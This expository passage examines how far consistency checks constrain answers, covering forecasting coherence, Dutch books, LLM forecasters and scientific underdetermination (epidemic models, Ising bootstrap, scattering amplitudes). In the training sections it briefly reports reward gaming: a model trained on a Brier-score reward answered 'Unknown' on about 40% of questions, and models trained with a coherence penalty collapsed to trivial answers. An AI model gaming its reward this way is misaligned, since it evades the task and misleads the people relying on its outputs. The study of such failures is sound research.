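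SWE-ABS's 19.78% falls within this range but doesn't narrow it, because it comes from other systems and other tests. The figure may also include undecidable cases. Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error, but they had no category for patches whose correctness the issue leaves open.

More tests can't settle these cases, because whoever writes a test for the reloaded chart must first decide whether the canvas should be there. A matplotlib developer could make that decision and add it to the issue. A single test would then be enough to check whether the existing patches are right on that point.

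## Forecasting studies: coherent probabilities and accurate ones

The right answer to a forecasting question depends on whether the event happens, so nobody can decide it the way Matplotlib's developers could decide what a correct patch must do. Until the outcome is known, people can only check whether a set of forecasts is *coherent*, meaning that it follows the laws of probability.

### Sure losses and possible worlds

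Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 60%. If the forecaster treats these probabilities as fair prices, they should be willing to pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost £1.20 and exactly one pays out, so the forecaster loses 20p whether or not it rains. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees a loss like this.

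Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts is coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against it, meaning no set of bets that guarantees a loss to someone who bets according to the forecasts. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that if no Dutch book exists against a model's forecasts, no further test of the same forecasts can show that they break the laws of probability. The check is therefore a complete test of whether the forecasts could all belong to one consistent set of beliefs.

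Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give de Finetti's result in a geometric form. A *possible world* is one way for all the events to turn out, written as a list of 1s and 0s. Forecasts are coherent exactly when they are a weighted average of possible worlds, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For two events A and B and the combined event "A and B", there are four possible worlds:

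| World | A | B | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both happen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| only A happens | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| only B happens | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| neither happens | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A has probability 0.6, B has 0.7 and "A and B" has 0.5, the weights on both events, only A, only B and neither are 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the forecasts are coherent. If "A and B" has 0.2 instead, the first three weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. These add up to 1.1, so the last would have to be −0.1, and the forecasts are incoherent. The same calculation shows that "A and B" can have any probability from 0.3 to 0.6, which is the kind of range partial identification gives. If the events were independent, the probability would be 0.42, but coherence doesn't require independence.

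The range of possible forecasts grows quickly with the number of events. Ten logically independent events, where no combination of outcomes is impossible, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible worlds. Their probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves 1,023 numbers to choose freely. If the forecaster states only the ten separate probabilities, any ten numbers between 0 and 1 are coherent. Coherence checks can rule out such forecasts only when the events are logically related.

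Even a complete set of coherent forecasts doesn't identify the actual world. Suppose a forecaster gives 99% to one world and divides the remaining 1% among the other 1,023. Swapping the first world's probability with any other's leaves the total at 1, so the new forecasts are also coherent. One set of forecasts could be right about nearly everything while the other is almost certain of something false. The laws of probability apply equally to all possible worlds, so this is another ambiguity that comes from a symmetry.

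### What coherence guarantees

Coherence brings a small but certain gain in accuracy. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their lowest expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. In an example from Predd and colleagues, someone who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.2425 for stating 0.65. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, because the same person would expect a penalty of 0.48 for stating 0.6 and only 0.47 for stating 0.65.

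Predd and colleagues proved that for any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent replacement with a lower total penalty in every possible world. For example, under squared error, forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain have a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Replacing both with 0.5 reduces the total to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and both totals are the same whether or not it rains.

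In a second example, a forecaster gives 0.95 to one event (say, a team winning a cup) and 0.55 to another that must happen if the first does (the team reaching the final). The nearest coherent forecast is 0.75 for both.

| Outcome | Total penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 | Total penalty for 0.75 and 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| wins the cup | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| loses in the final | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| misses the final | 1.205 | 1.125 |

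The proof is geometric. Coherent forecasts are weighted averages of the possible worlds, so they form a region without dents whose corners are those worlds. Moving from a point outside such a region to the nearest point inside it brings you closer to every corner. For the Brier score, the total penalty falls by at least the square of the distance moved, which is 0.02 in the rain example and 0.08 in the cup example. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains that each of the other proper scoring rules has its own measure of distance.

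Predd and colleagues also proved that no rival to a coherent forecast does at least as well in every possible world. This applies equally to a forecaster who gives 99% to a false world and one who gives 99% to the actual world, because the first would have scored better if the false world had been the actual one. The theorem guarantees an improvement only for incoherent forecasts, and the guaranteed improvement is small when the incoherence is slight.

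### Checks on chess engines and early forecasters

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues proposed consistency checks to find faults in models that outperform people. Their general rule is that when several inputs are related in a known way, the correct outputs must be related too.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero evaluates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Three checks were used on it in addition to rotating the board, the test described in the first section. A player with only one legal move has no choice, so making that move shouldn't change the evaluation. The evaluation should also barely change after the engine's own recommended move, because it already assumes best play. And exchanging the two players' positions should leave the evaluation the same for the player to move.

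| Check | Positions | Evaluations differ by more than 0.1 | Evaluations differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| play the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| exchange the players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | less than 0.01% |

Large failures were rare. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black while estimating a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. Giving the engine eight times as much search cut failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did, so a low failure rate on random positions doesn't mean that failures are hard for an opponent to find.

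The same researchers asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of events in 2025 and later. In 10.9% of cases, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. In 58.8% of cases, its answers strongly violated Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A.

Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong failures on negation fell to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those on Bayes' rule rose to 68.6%. They treat this as only slight evidence, but it suggests that a model can get better at passing one check without becoming more coherent overall.

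### Ten checks and a price for incoherence

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether coherence predicts accuracy. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All the answers became known in the summer of 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. The researchers built groups of logically related questions from these and asked each model every question separately.

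Their main measure imagines a trader who bets against the forecasts. If the trader changes an event's price from p to p′, the trader earns log p′ − log p if the event happens and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it doesn't. The measure is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee. For a forecast of p for an event and q for its negation, it is

−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

This is zero when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for a violation. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but these forecasts give about 0.057 because logarithms penalize errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

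The table lists the ten checks. The last two columns give the correlation, across models and prompting methods, between this measure and the Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means the more coherent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

| Check | What coherence requires | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and "not A" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
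| Paraphrase | two wordings of a question get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | if A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "A and B" is in the range that A and B allow | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" is in the range that A and B allow | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
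| Conditional | A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | A times "B if A" times "C if A and B" equals "A, B and C" | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals the average of "A if B" and "A if not B", weighted by the chance of B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks were the best guide to accuracy, possibly because they are harder to pass by accident. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, but fails both conditional checks and the "but" check. However, a forecaster with no knowledge of the world can still pass all ten by treating every event as an independent fair coin toss, which gives "A and B" a probability of 25%.

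Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both tasks. They correlated forecasting error with error on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and found correlations of 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions. The trading measure's overall correlations are only slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49. A second measure correlated more strongly with forecasting error, at 0.85 and 0.66. It compares the forecasts with those of an imaginary forecaster who runs a simulation many times and reports how often each event occurs.

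All these figures come from eight language models with a few prompting methods each, and the researchers excluded any forecaster that scored worse than always predicting 50%. With so few models and so many correlations, chance could explain some of the highest and lowest values.

### Why adjusted forecasts did not become more accurate

If coherence and accuracy go together, making forecasts coherent might make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. Their program took a question, generated related ones, and collected the model's forecast for each. It then calculated the coherent forecasts that a trader would use to profit from inconsistencies among the model's forecasts, and returned the new forecast for the first question. Some versions repeated this up to four times.

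The program became more coherent on the checks it used for the adjustment, but it didn't reliably improve on other checks or on the Brier score.

This may seem to contradict Predd and colleagues' theorem, but their guarantee covers the total penalty over all the related questions, while the program reported only one answer. In the rain example, changing 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 always lowers the total. If it rains, however, the penalty on "Will it rain?" rises from 0.16 to 0.25, and the whole gain comes from "Will it stay dry?", where the penalty falls from 0.36 to 0.25. If it rains a fraction r of the time, the average penalty on the first question changes by

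0.09r − 0.11(1 − r) = 0.20r − 0.11.

So the adjustment helps on that question if it rains less than 55% of the time and hurts if it rains more often. When two forecasts are incoherent, at least one of them is wrong, but we can't tell from the incoherence alone which to trust more.

The adjusted forecasts weren't fully coherent either. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording and 0.7 to a rewording of that, the program adjusts the first to about 0.55 and the second to about 0.65. The two still differ because each is calculated from a different pair of forecasts.

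### Dutch books against fifteen models

Separate checks can miss a contradiction among many answers. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) avoids this by searching every combination of bets on a fixed set of events. It uses events about stock returns because the logical relations between them are certain.

They divide a stock's possible returns for the next trading day into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or more, measured in standard deviations of the stock's recent returns. An event is any combination of these ranges except none or all four, so there are 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events. In each conversation, a model sees the stock's last 60 daily returns and gives the probability of one event.

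A linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation, then finds the bets with the highest guaranteed profit when the stakes add up to at most 1. That profit is also the smallest number d for which changing each forecast by at most d can make the whole set coherent.

In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A trader who stakes a third of a unit on each of the smaller ranges and a third against the larger one gains about 0.011 whatever the return. Raising the first two forecasts by 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount would remove the contradiction.

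The main experiment covered 15 models and 100 combinations of stock and date from late 2025. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with 0.1994, nearly 100 times as much. Average Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157.

More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this link is unavoidable because incoherence itself worsens the Brier score. A profit of 0.1994 means that at least one of the 14 forecasts has to move by about 0.2 to make the set coherent. By Predd and colleagues' theorem, making the forecasts coherent would lower the average Brier score by at least 0.2²/14, or about 0.003, which is a noticeable share of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst scores. General ability probably explains some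 of the rest of the link, as in the earlier study.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. Asking about all 14 events at once reduced the profit almost to the level that rounding alone would cause. A model that sees all the events can choose four probabilities for the four ranges and add them up as needed, which ensures coherence even if the four numbers are inaccurate.

Irrelevant remarks had the opposite effect, and some raised the profit about tenfold. The largest increases came from remarks expressing a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and a user's optimism. Even a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% made the forecasts less coherent. Randomness wasn't the main cause of incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

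### Calibration is a separate property

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they give a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Neither calibration nor coherence guarantees the other.

Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example of a calibrated but incoherent forecaster. An event happens half the time. The forecaster gives it a probability of 1 whenever it will happen and 0 whenever it won't, but always gives a probability of 0.5 that it won't happen. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, but the two probabilities always add up to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1.

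Some incoherence proves miscalibration. Suppose a model's answers average 60% over many questions and also 60% over their negations. The true frequencies must add up to 100%, so the averages are 20 percentage points too high in total, even if nobody learns the outcomes. Kato works out how much miscalibration such reasoning can prove in general. In tests on four predictors and two collections of labelled texts, all seven final results proved some miscalibration, from 0.029 to 0.194 on a scale from 0 to 1. A result of zero would not have shown whether a predictor was well calibrated, because a perfectly coherent predictor can be badly calibrated.

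Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that methods that seemed well calibrated could still be incoherent, giving lower confidence to logically easier questions 31% of the time. Common techniques for reducing calibration error left these violations unchanged.

### Training for coherence and training on outcomes

Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit as a penalty during training, alongside other training signals, because a coherent model could still hold any beliefs. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) tested a version of this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model judged factual claims instead of making forecasts, so labels were available.

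In the first experiment, the model learned from labelled facts and was also penalized whenever a trader could profit from its answers to a claim and its negation, or to the same claim in two formats. The typical profit on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But two of the four runs ended at chance level on a test of simple reasoning. Some of the models had moved every probability to 0.5, and others had become very confident in answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Both kinds of answers are coherent, so the penalty did not push the models away from them.

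The second experiment added labels, where the truth was known, for the claims that the trader was betting on. Eight of ten runs now avoided collapse, and average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without the coherence penalty. The labels may not account for all of the improvement, because this experiment also used a separate labelled test to select the best version of each model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, one run in four still collapsed.

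Dragonevskiy also tried moving an untrained model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, which takes less computation. This raised the share of correct answers on negation pairs from 52.7% to 61.2%, but lowered it on pairs of rewordings from 50.0% to 46.8%. The drop is compatible with Predd and colleagues' theorem, because the theorem concerns total squared error rather than the number of correct answers. For example, if a model gives two wordings of a true claim probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7, one answer is right. Replacing both with their average of 0.4 makes both wrong, even though it lowers the total squared error.

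Researchers mostly train forecasting models on the outcomes of events. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. They rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for accurate confidence. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses a similar method, in which a model makes four forecasts of an event and learns from their scores once the outcome is known.

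A reward based on actual outcomes can still have a trivial solution. When Chandak and colleagues used only a version of the Brier score as the reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, which avoids any penalty for being wrong. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced the share of these answers to about 4%.

Training on outcomes made the model more accurate and better calibrated, but had a mixed effect on coherence. On Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, the average guaranteed profit fell by 15% according to the detailed results, though the main text gives 44%. Violations of the "and" check fell by 75%, but violations of the negation check, the simplest of the ten, rose by 46%. So a model can become a better forecaster while becoming less consistent about whether something will or won't happen.

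### Resolved questions as anchors

A question *resolves* when its outcome becomes known. The outcome is then an anchor, because it fits some coherent forecasts better than others. With ten logically independent yes-or-no events, each resolution halves the number of possible worlds, so after all ten only the actual world remains and there is nothing left to forecast. Resolved questions help with new forecasts only by providing evidence about the forecaster.

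A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, because an event given a 70% chance may not happen even if the forecast was reasonable. Suppose two forecasters predict a series of unrelated events, each with a true probability of 70%. One always answers 70% and the other always answers 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by an average of 0.01 per question, but the difference on single questions has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes about 340 questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

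Tournaments now provide this kind of evidence for short-range questions, and AI systems have improved quickly. In February 2026, Metaculus reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its regularly updated set of questions. Parity here means a difference too small to detect statistically (Telling the Future, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

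In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future, whose author works with one of the competing companies, had warned in August that such tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests of AI against people. Even so, several results now indicate that the best AI forecasters are at least close to the best humans on questions of this type.

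This record may not hold for other types of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts there thought that AI had improved since but was still behind the top human forecasters. Conditional questions also yield fewer anchors, because they resolve only if the condition is met. If the condition has a 5% chance, it takes about 20 such questions on average to get one outcome.

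Developers can collect anchors faster by testing a model on past events that happened after its training data ended, but they must keep the answers out of the questions and background material. Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' system initially selected contained the answer. A model trained on such questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer instead of predicting it.

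### Forecasts that will not resolve for years

Long-range forecasts have the fewest anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, and the system answered 7%. Another system could match its forecasts on every question that resolves this year and still answer 40% to this one. The two systems would get the same scores on this year's questions, and both could be perfectly coherent.

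There is some evidence that forecasts of more distant events are less accurate. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which the best human forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Chandak and colleagues found that their models' accuracy fell gradually as the questions' resolution dates moved from May to August 2025. Neither result covers more than a year, so extending the trend to 2040 is a guess.

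Coherence checks work on forecasts no matter how far ahead they look. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's stock return 2, 5 and 10 years ahead, and found average guaranteed profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. These are three to four times the profit for next-day forecasts, but they don't grow between 2 and 10 years. Accuracy may well change differently as forecasts look further ahead. The correlations that support using coherence as a stand-in for accuracy come from questions that resolved within days or months, and nobody can yet measure them for forecasts a decade ahead.

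Earlier events can still test part of a long-range forecast. Suppose infections can halve by 2040 only if regulators approve a new preventive product by 2034, and the system gives approval a 20% chance and halving a 7% chance. These forecasts meet the coherence requirement that halving be no more likely than approval, and they imply a 35% chance that infections will halve if regulators approve a product. If regulators approve no such product by 2034, it will already be clear that infections won't halve by 2040. If they do approve one, that outcome helps to score the 20% forecast, but the 35% forecast can't be scored until 2040.

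## Case studies from science: how far theory and data fix a law

Two forecasting systems can agree on every question that resolves this year and still disagree about 2040. Scientific theories can likewise match everything anyone has measured and differ about something nobody has measured yet. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, because the evidence doesn't determine which theory to believe.

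The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives an everyday example in *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, but if they bought both fruits, they could have bought one, two, three or four oranges. The total is a partial constraint that leaves four possible answers, and counting the oranges would show which is correct.

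### Rival theories

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early 1900s that scientists can't test a hypothesis by itself. To predict a planet's path from Newton's law of gravity, for example, they also need a list of the other bodies that pull on it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law and added a planet to the list, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted path, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. This time the law was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity replaced it in 1915. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further than Duhem, arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

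The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes this *holist* problem from a *contrastive* one, in which different theories fit the evidence equally well. Artificial rivals are easy to produce. For example, any theory has a rival that claims only that the theory's observable consequences are true. Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, objects that citing such a rival changes the subject, because the rival offers no other account of what lies behind the observations.

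Serious rivals are much harder to construct, and they may not fit the evidence equally well for long. In a 1991 article, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that theories are equivalent only relative to the instruments and background assumptions of the time, so later evidence can favor one over another.

Stanford is concerned with theories that nobody has thought of. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated the alternatives they know of, but in many past cases a theory proposed later fitted the same evidence. In 1850, for example, the known motions of the planets supported general relativity at least as well as Newton's law, but no one could compare the two because general relativity had not yet been proposed. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, replies that Stanford gives no evidence that today's accepted theories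 are likely to have plausible unconceived rivals. The dispute depends on how well past failures to think of alternatives predict present ones, which probably varies by field.

### An epidemic with two futures

The standard model of an epidemic divides people into those who are susceptible, infected and recovered. If s, i and r are the three groups' shares of the population, they change according to

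ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi.

The infection rate β is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. The recovery rate γ is the share of infected people who recover each day, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average.

At the start, nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − γ. The table compares two diseases with the same β − γ.

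| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate β | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Recovery rate γ | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Early growth rate | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| Average length of infection | 3.3 days | 10 days |
| People infected by each early case, β/γ | 1.67 | 3 |
| Share eventually infected | 68% | 94% |

The last row comes from dividing the first equation by the third, which shows that s = e^(−(β/γ)r) if almost everyone starts out susceptible. When the epidemic is over, nobody is infected, so the share z who have had the disease satisfies

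1 − z = e^(−(β/γ)z).

For disease A, z = 0.68 makes both sides about 0.32.

Early case counts can't distinguish the two diseases, however accurate they are. Measuring how long people stay infectious would distinguish them, and doctors can do this by testing patients repeatedly. If people stay infectious for D days, each early case infects 1 + 0.2D people. If D could be any length, the early growth rate is compatible with almost any share of the population eventually being infected, from 0% to 100%. If D is between four and six days, the range narrows to between 73% and 84%.

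Waiting would also distinguish the two diseases, because the growth rate falls as people become immune. By the time 20% of the population has been infected, the growth rate is 0.10 for disease A and 0.14 for disease B. But many people have been ill by then, and the comparison requires knowing what share of infections the official counts miss.

Measuring D determines the final share only if the model is right. Suppose people become infectious after an average delay of five days, then stay infectious for five days. With the same early growth, each case infects (1 + 0.2 × 5)², or four, people, and 98% eventually catch the disease, compared with 80% without the delay. Someone who measured D but didn't consider a delay would report a single answer that could be wrong.

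### The Ising model and the conformal bootstrap

In the epidemic example, most of the work falls to measurement. In some parts of physics, consistency conditions do nearly all of it.

The *Ising model* is a grid of tiny magnets that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. At low temperatures most of the magnets point the same way, and at high temperatures they are disordered. At the critical temperature in between, aligned patches of every size appear. In three dimensions, the model's large-scale behaviour at this temperature is the same as that of certain real magnets, and of water at the temperature and pressure where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable.

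Two numbers, Δσ and Δε, determine the main features of this behaviour. The correlation between two magnets a distance x apart falls in proportion to 1/x^(2Δσ). The correlation between the local energies at two points falls in the same way, with Δε in place of Δσ.

The *conformal bootstrap* calculates these numbers without simulating any magnets. It assumes that the critical state looks the same after any transformation that preserves angles, such as magnification. We can then calculate a relationship among four points in two ways, by pairing the first with the second and the third with the fourth, or the first with the fourth and the second with the third. Both calculations must give the same result.

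Physicists exclude a candidate pair of values by showing that the two calculations can't agree. In the simplest case, agreement means that certain lists of numbers, multiplied by unknown nonnegative weights, add up to zero in every position. Suppose the only possible lists were (2, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, 1). Their entries sum to 1, 2 and 2, which are all positive, so the weighted lists can't add up to (0, 0) unless every weight is zero, which the theory forbids. In the real problem there are infinitely many possible lists, and a computer searches for a single way of combining the entries that gives a positive result for every list. If it finds one, the candidate is impossible; otherwise the candidate stays in the allowed region.

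According to the review *Bootstrap and Amplitudes* (2020), applying these conditions to three correlations at once excludes a large region and leaves a small island around the values expected for the Ising model. The island also depends on an assumption, stated in *Precision Islands in the Ising and O(N) Models* (2016), that at most two quantities need adjusting to reach the critical point, one that changes sign when every magnet flips and one that doesn't. This matches experience with water, where an experimenter has to adjust the temperature and the pressure.

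In *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024) added conditions involving the stress tensor, which describes the flow of energy and momentum. The digits in brackets give the uncertainty in the last digits shown, so 0.5181489(10) means 0.5181489 ± 0.0000010.

| Method | Δσ | Δε |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | 0.518142(20) | 1.41265(13) |
| Earlier bootstrap | 0.5181489(10) | 1.412625(10) |
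| Bootstrap with the stress tensor | 0.518148806(24) | 1.41262528(29) |

The new allowed region is 40 to 50 times smaller than the old one. It still contains infinitely many pairs of values, but any two pairs differ by less than a millionth in both numbers, so the constraints determine the answer precisely enough for almost any practical purpose.

The simulation is an independent check, because it starts from the magnets themselves and doesn't assume the angle-preserving symmetry. Its results agree with the bootstrap's within their uncertainty. The review *3D Ising Model* (2020) also compares the bootstrap's predictions with laboratory measurements and finds the predictions more precise.

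Shrinking the region requires new conditions as well as more computing. Chang and colleagues explain that for any fixed, finite set of conditions, the bounds converge with more computing, but usually not to a single theory. They also recalculated the earlier region and found it slightly larger than published, so even a rigorous method can give too narrow a range if the calculation isn't thorough enough.

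Precise results derived from consistency conditions can also conflict with experiment. A related model describes how liquid helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction. An experiment aboard a space shuttle measured how the heat capacity changes near this transition, and the result differed from simulations by about eight standard deviations. The 2016 bootstrap calculation favoured the simulations but wasn't precise enough to settle the matter, and a more precise calculation in 2019 also agreed with the simulations. As in Duhem's argument, we can't tell from this disagreement alone whether the measurement contains an error or the model leaves out something about real helium.

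### Counting the parameters of a scattering amplitude

Physicists use a formula called a *scattering amplitude* to calculate how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. To bootstrap an amplitude, they write a general formula with unknown coefficients and impose conditions until, ideally, every coefficient is fixed.

Dixon, Drummond and colleagues did this for seven particles in planar N = 4 super-Yang-Mills theory in *Heptagons from the Steinmann Cluster Bootstrap* (2016). This theory is a highly symmetric relative of the theory of the strong nuclear force, but it doesn't describe real particles. Physicists calculate its amplitudes as a series of ever finer corrections, numbered by "loops".

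The researchers worked with the *symbol* of each correction, which records most of the formula as a combination of words in a 42-letter alphabet. Each letter stands for an expression in the particles' momenta. At three loops the words have six letters, so there are 42⁶ (about 5.5 billion) possible words. Rules about which letters can come first and which can follow each other reduce these to 3,192 independent combinations. For one arrangement of the particles' spins, the amplitude has 15 parts, each with one unknown coefficient for each combination, or 15 × 3,192 = 47,880 in total.

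The table shows how many coefficients remain free after each further condition.

| Condition | One loop | Two loops | Three loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting formula | 420 | 4,830 | 47,880 |
| The last letters agree with supersymmetry | 42 | 85 | 226 |
| Renumbering the particles in a circle, or reversing their order, changes nothing | 5 | 11 | 31 |
| The formula behaves properly when two particles move in parallel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

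Zero free coefficients means that exactly one formula remains, because the researchers did find a formula that meets every condition.

The one-loop and two-loop formulas match earlier independent calculations. When two of the seven particles move in parallel, the three-loop formula becomes the known result for six particles. For another arrangement of spins, the conditions determined a four-loop formula with 105,403,942 terms.

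These tables also show that it is hard to say how much a single condition contributes, because the number of unknowns it eliminates depends on when it is applied. Applied first, the supersymmetry condition eliminates 47,654 of the 47,880 unknowns. When the researchers left it out and used the other conditions, plus one that excludes false infinities, only one free coefficient remained. Applied last, the supersymmetry condition would therefore have only one unknown left to eliminate. Without it or some substitute, the constraints are still partial, because any multiple of one particular expression can be added to the answer without violating them.

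A redundant constraint can still be useful. At three loops, for one arrangement of spins, the supersymmetry condition seems to imply one of the rules about neighbouring letters, apart from some simple products of known functions. Using that rule from the start nevertheless makes the calculation much smaller.

The count applies to symbols, which omit some terms of the full formula. Completing the formula can introduce new unknowns, but *A Symbol of Uniqueness* (2014), an earlier study of the same amplitude, points out that it can also eliminate candidates whose symbols looked acceptable. The count also depends on the 42-letter alphabet, which physicists inferred from earlier results. If the true amplitude needed another letter, it wouldn't be among the candidates. Agreement with independent calculations makes this unlikely for the cases in the table.

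### How much data an axiom replaces

The two bootstraps use almost no data. At the other extreme, a program can search for a formula that fits measurements without using any theory. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2023) reports that one such program, AI-Feynman, recovered all 100 physical laws in a test with 100,000 exact observations of each. With ten slightly noisy observations, it recovered 40 of the 81 laws tested.

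AI-Hilbert combines theory and data. A user supplies measurements and a set of axioms, which have to be polynomial equations or inequalities. The system searches for a polynomial law that fits the measurements and can be built by multiplying the axioms by other polynomials and adding the results. Those multipliers are a proof that anyone can check. If no exact proof exists, the system can look for a law close to one the axioms imply.

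Axioms can take the place of data. Suppose the true law is x = y, and the system is given the axioms x² + y² = 2 and y = x³, whose only real solutions are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Without the axioms, the system needs four data points to find a cubic formula that holds whenever x = y, because a cubic that is zero at four points on a line is zero along the whole line. With them, it needs only two, because the axioms already force the formula to be zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which lie on the same line.

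(The formula found this way can have other solutions too. The one in the paper also holds when x is 0 and y is 2, although the paper treats it as equivalent to x = y. The paper also reports getting x − y itself from one data point by favouring short formulas. But x − y isn't a combination of the two axioms, as the method requires, because the axioms also have complex solutions in which x and y differ.)

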